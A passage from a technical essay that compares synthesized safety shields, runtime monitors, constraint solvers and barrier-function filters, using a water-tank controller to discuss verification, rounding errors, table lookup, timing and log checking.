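The shield has to be synthesized again from a corrected environment model. This is hardly a burden for the tank, whose shield Alshiekh and colleagues computed in less than a second, but it would be a clear disadvantage for a system whose synthesis takes hours.

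The monitor needs no change because its formula doesn't include the flows. If the old shield is still in use and the valve opens at 93 liters, the monitor correctly reports a violation at second 3.

An outdated shield is sometimes safe but too strict. If the maximum inflow fell to 1 liter per second, the valve could safely open at 96 liters, but the shield would still open it at 93. If the pump is stronger than the old model assumes, a solver with the old coefficient also opens the valve at 93 liters and lets the tank overflow, just as the shield does. The solver is easier to update, but with either one, somebody has to notice that the pump is stronger.

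### Inspecting and verifying

The tank's winning region contains 585 states, excluding the paradise state. A program can verify the shield by checking that every allowed action in each state leads only to states in the region, which means checking 1,924 transitions. The check doesn't depend on the synthesis software, so it would reveal a bug in that software. Once the shield passes, the engineer only has to repeat the check if the model or the rules change.

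The constraints are easier to read. Two lines describe the flows, two give the level limits and four express the valve rule. A person can check these eight lines against the English rules much more easily than they could check a table of 585 states. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that a winning region is harder to interpret and takes longer to compute than a single controller for the same rules.

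However, correct constraints don't guarantee a correct plan. The solver is a large program, and it works with rounded numbers. In the standard encoding, the variable *z* for the comparison *level* ≥ 98 is connected to the level by

```
level − 98  ≥  −K · (1 − z)
```

Suppose the solver accepts 0.999999 as close enough to 1, and the engineer has set K to 1,000,000. The right side is then −1, so a level of 97 liters can satisfy "at least 98". With K = 100, the error would be only 0.0001 liters.

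A separate program can catch such errors by checking the finished plan. For the tank, it would run the planned valve settings through the valve monitor and calculate the highest and lowest possible levels. This takes a few additions and table lookups per planned second, far less computation than finding the plan. The engineer has to trust only the small checker. The checker has to run on every plan, whereas a shield's table can be checked once for all later decisions.

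### Table lookup and measured delays

The tank's shield can store the valve settings it allows in 150 bytes. For each of the 600 combinations of valve state and level, it needs one bit for whether the valve may be open in the next second and one for whether it may be closed, for a total of 1,200 bits.

Some optimizers can work by lookup too. *Explicit model predictive control* solves the optimization problem in advance for every possible starting state. If the system and constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, the solution divides the states into regions, each with a linear formula for the best action. During operation, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates its formula. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the horizon and the number of constraints, a size problem much like the shield's. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based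 Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) covers explicit versions of barrier-function filters.

For the tank, an engineer could solve the three-second problem once for each of the 600 combinations. A table of the first settings that the constraints permit would match the shield in every winning state. A table of the *best* first settings would be a complete controller, but the engineer would have to recompute it whenever the objective changed. Lookup is therefore an advantage of computing in advance, whether from an automaton or a set of inequalities.

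Some shields have to call a solver, such as the shield of Rodríguez and colleagues, which combines one with an automaton. On 13 specifications, computing the final output took an average of 0.157 milliseconds, compared with 0.557 for an earlier method. Choosing the safe number closest to the controller's own raised the average only to about 0.171 milliseconds. The automaton's part took about 0.2 microseconds according to their text and about 2 according to their table. Even with the larger value, the solver accounts for nearly all of the delay.

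Measurements of other filters come from different tasks. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), a learned barrier-function filter took less than 5 milliseconds per decision. Predictive controllers with horizons of 15 and 20 steps also finished within the time between two measurements on average, but their averages cover only the optimization. An average is also a poor guide to the slowest case, which matters most for safety. A table lookup takes nearly the same time in every state, while a mixed-integer solver's time can vary widely between problems.

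None of these studies timed a compiled temporal-logic shield and a constraint solver on the same task and the same computer. The timings also leave out much of the preparation work. A shield requires synthesis, a learned filter requires training data, and constraints can be ready as soon as the engineer has written them, unless they need a terminal set. Memory use is also hard to compare. The tank's table needs 150 bytes, but the shield by Heck and colleagues that limits the risk over a whole run needed about 430 megabytes in one task.

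All of this makes little difference for the tank, because the controller has a full second for each decision and few valve sequences to choose from. Lookup becomes valuable when a decision is due every few milliseconds, the processor is very small, or the mixed-integer program is much larger.

### Checking logs and executed plans

A monitor can check the log of any system that records the labels used in the specification, including a plant with a human operator or a language-model agent from another company. An optimizer has no role in such a system because the operator or agent already chooses the actions.

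The constraints themselves can still be useful. Take the valve settings *closed, open, open, closed*, which become 0, 1, 1, 0. Inserting them into the inequality for the third second gives

```
v(1) − v(0)  ≤  v(3)
      1 − 0  ≤  0
```

This is false, so the log breaks the valve rule at the fourth entry, where the monitor also reports the violation. Because all the values are fixed, a short program can evaluate the inequalities without a solver. That program is also a monitor, although nobody compiled it from an automaton.

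With this approach, the engineer must leave out the flow equations, because a log in which the level rises by 3 liters in a second would violate them even if it satisfied every rule. Rules without a time limit also need additional memory. To check *close* U *low*, the program has to remember whether the level has already dropped below 20 liters, which is the same information as the compiled monitor's state. A checker for a short rule is easy to write by hand. Compilation is more useful for large sets of rules and for complicated formulas, where a programmer could easily forget a case.

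A monitor is also useful on a system that has an optimizer, because it checks what the system did, not what the optimizer planned. This is especially important with soft constraints, which let the solver return a plan even when it has to break a rule. If the tank reaches 100 liters because the solver relaxed the upper limit, the monitor records the violation.

A formula can also hold at every discrete step and still fail between steps in the continuous system, as Sadraddini and Belta caution. A robot that plans in one-second steps could be on one side of a thin wall at one step and on the other side at the next. A monitor that reads the robot's position 100 times per second can detect the collision. The tank doesn't have this problem, because within one second its level moves in only one direction.

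### Including the rules in the controller's own decisions

A filter corrects the actions of a controller that may have been designed without the safety rules, while an optimizer can include those rules from the start. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* compares filtering, which changes one action at a time, with optimizing performance directly under the safety constraints. Planning over more future steps makes it more likely that the optimization problem at the next step will also have a solution.

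In the experiments in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, adding filters generally raised safety rates and made unsafe policies about as safe as policies trained for safety, although the effect on task cost varied. A learning method that included the barrier condition in its own choice of actions was safe in every test and had a lower total cost than filtered controllers trained with another algorithm. This is some evidence that including the constraint improves performance, but the different learning algorithms may account for part of the gap.

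An agent that learns under a shield can also adapt to the rules, so correcting actions from outside is mainly a disadvantage for controllers that were finished before the shield was added.

Optimization-based filters can also enforce goals beyond safety. Milios and colleagues add *stability* guarantees, which range from staying near a target to eventually converging to it. A tank filter with such a guarantee could bring the level back toward 50 liters, whereas a safety shield allows any level from which the tank can stay safe.

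A full planner, however, also needs an objective it can compute. A solver can find a plan that keeps the tank from overflowing, but it can't find the safe plan that uses the least energy until someone has measured or learned how energy use depends on the water level.
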